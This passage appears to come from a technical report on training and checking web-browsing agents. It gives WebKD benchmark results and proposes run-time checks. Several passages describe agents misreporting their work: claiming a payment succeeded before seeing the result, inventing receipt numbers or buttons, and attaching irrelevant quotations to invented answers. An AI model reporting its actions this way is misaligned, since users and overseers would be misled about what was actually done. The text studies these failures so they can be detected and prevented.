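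The next table shows success on TimeWarp, a benchmark of self-hosted sites in designs from different periods of the web. GPT-5.5 itself reached 70.9%.

| Training | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| Imitation of actions only | 9.7 | 12.3 | 19.4 |
| Imitation of thoughts and actions | 29.8 | 25.2 | 29.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 30.4 | 26.5 | 20.7 |
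| Teacher takes over and finishes failed attempts | 25.6 | 25.0 | 34.3 |
| WebKD | 41.1 | 34.6 | 39.8 |

WebKD did best with all three students, using only 15 failed attempts and 392 training steps. Finding and correcting the errors used 17% of the teacher's input tokens, and most of the rest went into the original demonstrations. On live websites, however, every method scored below 8%. The second and third rows add to the evidence that thoughts help a student complete tasks.

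The wording of the corrections mattered. When GPT-5.5 wrote in its own style, the 4B student reached 33.0% instead of 41.1%.

The filter removed 40 of the 403 rewritten steps (9.9%), so even a strong teacher with the student's view of the page may write something unsupported in about one step in ten. A related test in the paper takes quoted text, numbers, element identifiers and capitalised names from a passage and searches for them in the task and in every page seen so far. It would catch an invented receipt number, but it would miss "the payment went through" and wrongly flag a correctly calculated total. Giving passages that failed this test less weight in training didn't help (35.9% against 37.4% with equal weights), although the researchers only tried this on data that the filter had already cleaned.

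Ishmam and Marino also sorted all 309 attempts of each 4B student by outcome. The student whose teacher took over had the fewest unsupported answers among the trained agents, 27, even though WebKD completed far more tasks. But 36.6% of that student's attempts ended in a loop, compared with 8.7% for WebKD, and an agent stuck in a loop gives no answer. Of this student's remaining attempts, about 14% ended in an unsupported answer. A developer who counts only unsupported answers could therefore mistake an agent that rarely finishes for an honest one.

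### Refusing an impossible action

The program that runs an agent can check each action before carrying it out. If an agent that reads accessibility trees tries to click "Submit", the program looks for that button in the tree. If the button isn't there, the program blocks the click and returns the reason: "This page has no 'Submit' button. Its buttons are 'Confirm Payment' and 'Cancel'." Each blocked action requires another call to the model. If a third of the agent's actions are invalid, as with the untuned Qwen model on live websites, and each retry is as likely to fail, the agent needs about 1.5 calls for every valid action.

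Caccia and colleagues used a limited version of these checks. If the program couldn't parse an answer, it sent the agent a description of the mistake and prompted it again, up to four times. If an action caused an error, the error appeared in the agent's next input. They describe the retries as mainly useful for weaker models but don't report success rates with and without them.

Refusing an invalid command always prevents it from running, but the agent makes progress only if it can use the reason given for the refusal. Some fine-tuned agents repeat an invalid command after an error message, as the renaming experiments showed. The student that opened with click('a324') regardless of the page would probably repeat that command after a refusal. One fine-tuned terminal agent repeated itself after 55.5% of errors. If each repeat is independent of the last, an agent with that rate will repeat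 the command four times in a row in about 9% of cases (0.555⁴), though real loops are probably more persistent. The program therefore needs a limit on repeats, after which it goes back a page or stops and tells the user what failed.

Giving the model a numbered list of valid actions prevents most refusals by the program, but an uncertain model may then choose arbitrarily, as GPT-5-nano did. Steering the model with a probe has a similar limit. After a refusal, a developer could delete the model's thought for that step and keep only the program's message, because a later step might otherwise treat an invented button as real.

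Agents that click on coordinates don't name the element they target, so a check could refuse their actions only by comparing the thought with the element under the click, which is less reliable.

### A fresh page before "done", and a quotation for each fact

Some agents can claim success before seeing any result. One version of Caccia and colleagues' agent could issue several actions in one response, so it could in principle click "Confirm Payment" and tell the user the payment had gone through before seeing the resulting page. A program can prevent this by holding back the final message until the page has loaded and the agent has received a new observation. For a payment, the order history would be better evidence than the page currently open.

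WebKD's 4B student took a median of 6.1 seconds per step and 38.8 seconds per task, so one more step would add about 16% to the task time. The benefit is harder to estimate. In MIRAGE-Bench, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ignored visible evidence of a failed action far more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, so a new page will probably help some agents much more than others. A program that also compares the pages before and after the action could notify the agent directly if nothing changed.

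The program can require the agent to quote the source of facts in its final answer. An agent that reports receipt number 4471 would have to add the words "Receipt 4471" and the step at which it read them. The program then searches the saved page for those words and returns the answer to the agent if they aren't there. This works like the text search in WebKD, except that it checks a trained agent. Neither Ishmam and Marino nor Bai and colleagues tested such a rule at run time. Text pages require only storage, a search and a slightly longer answer, while screenshots require text recognition or a judge. An evaluation like WebGym's would take about 17 model calls for an average attempt of 13 steps with three required facts, which is more than the agent itself makes.

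An agent can attach a real quotation to a false claim, so a person or another model has to judge whether the quotation supports it. The words "Payment received" might come from a help page that explains what customers see after paying, and a genuine price might belong to the product next to the one the user wanted. Some claims need more than one quotation, such as the claim that one option is the cheapest, which needs a quotation for every option. Others can't be quoted at all, such as the claim that a form has no discount field. The rule should also let the agent report without a quotation that it couldn't find something. Otherwise, an agent with nothing to quote has a reason to attach an irrelevant sentence to an invented answer.
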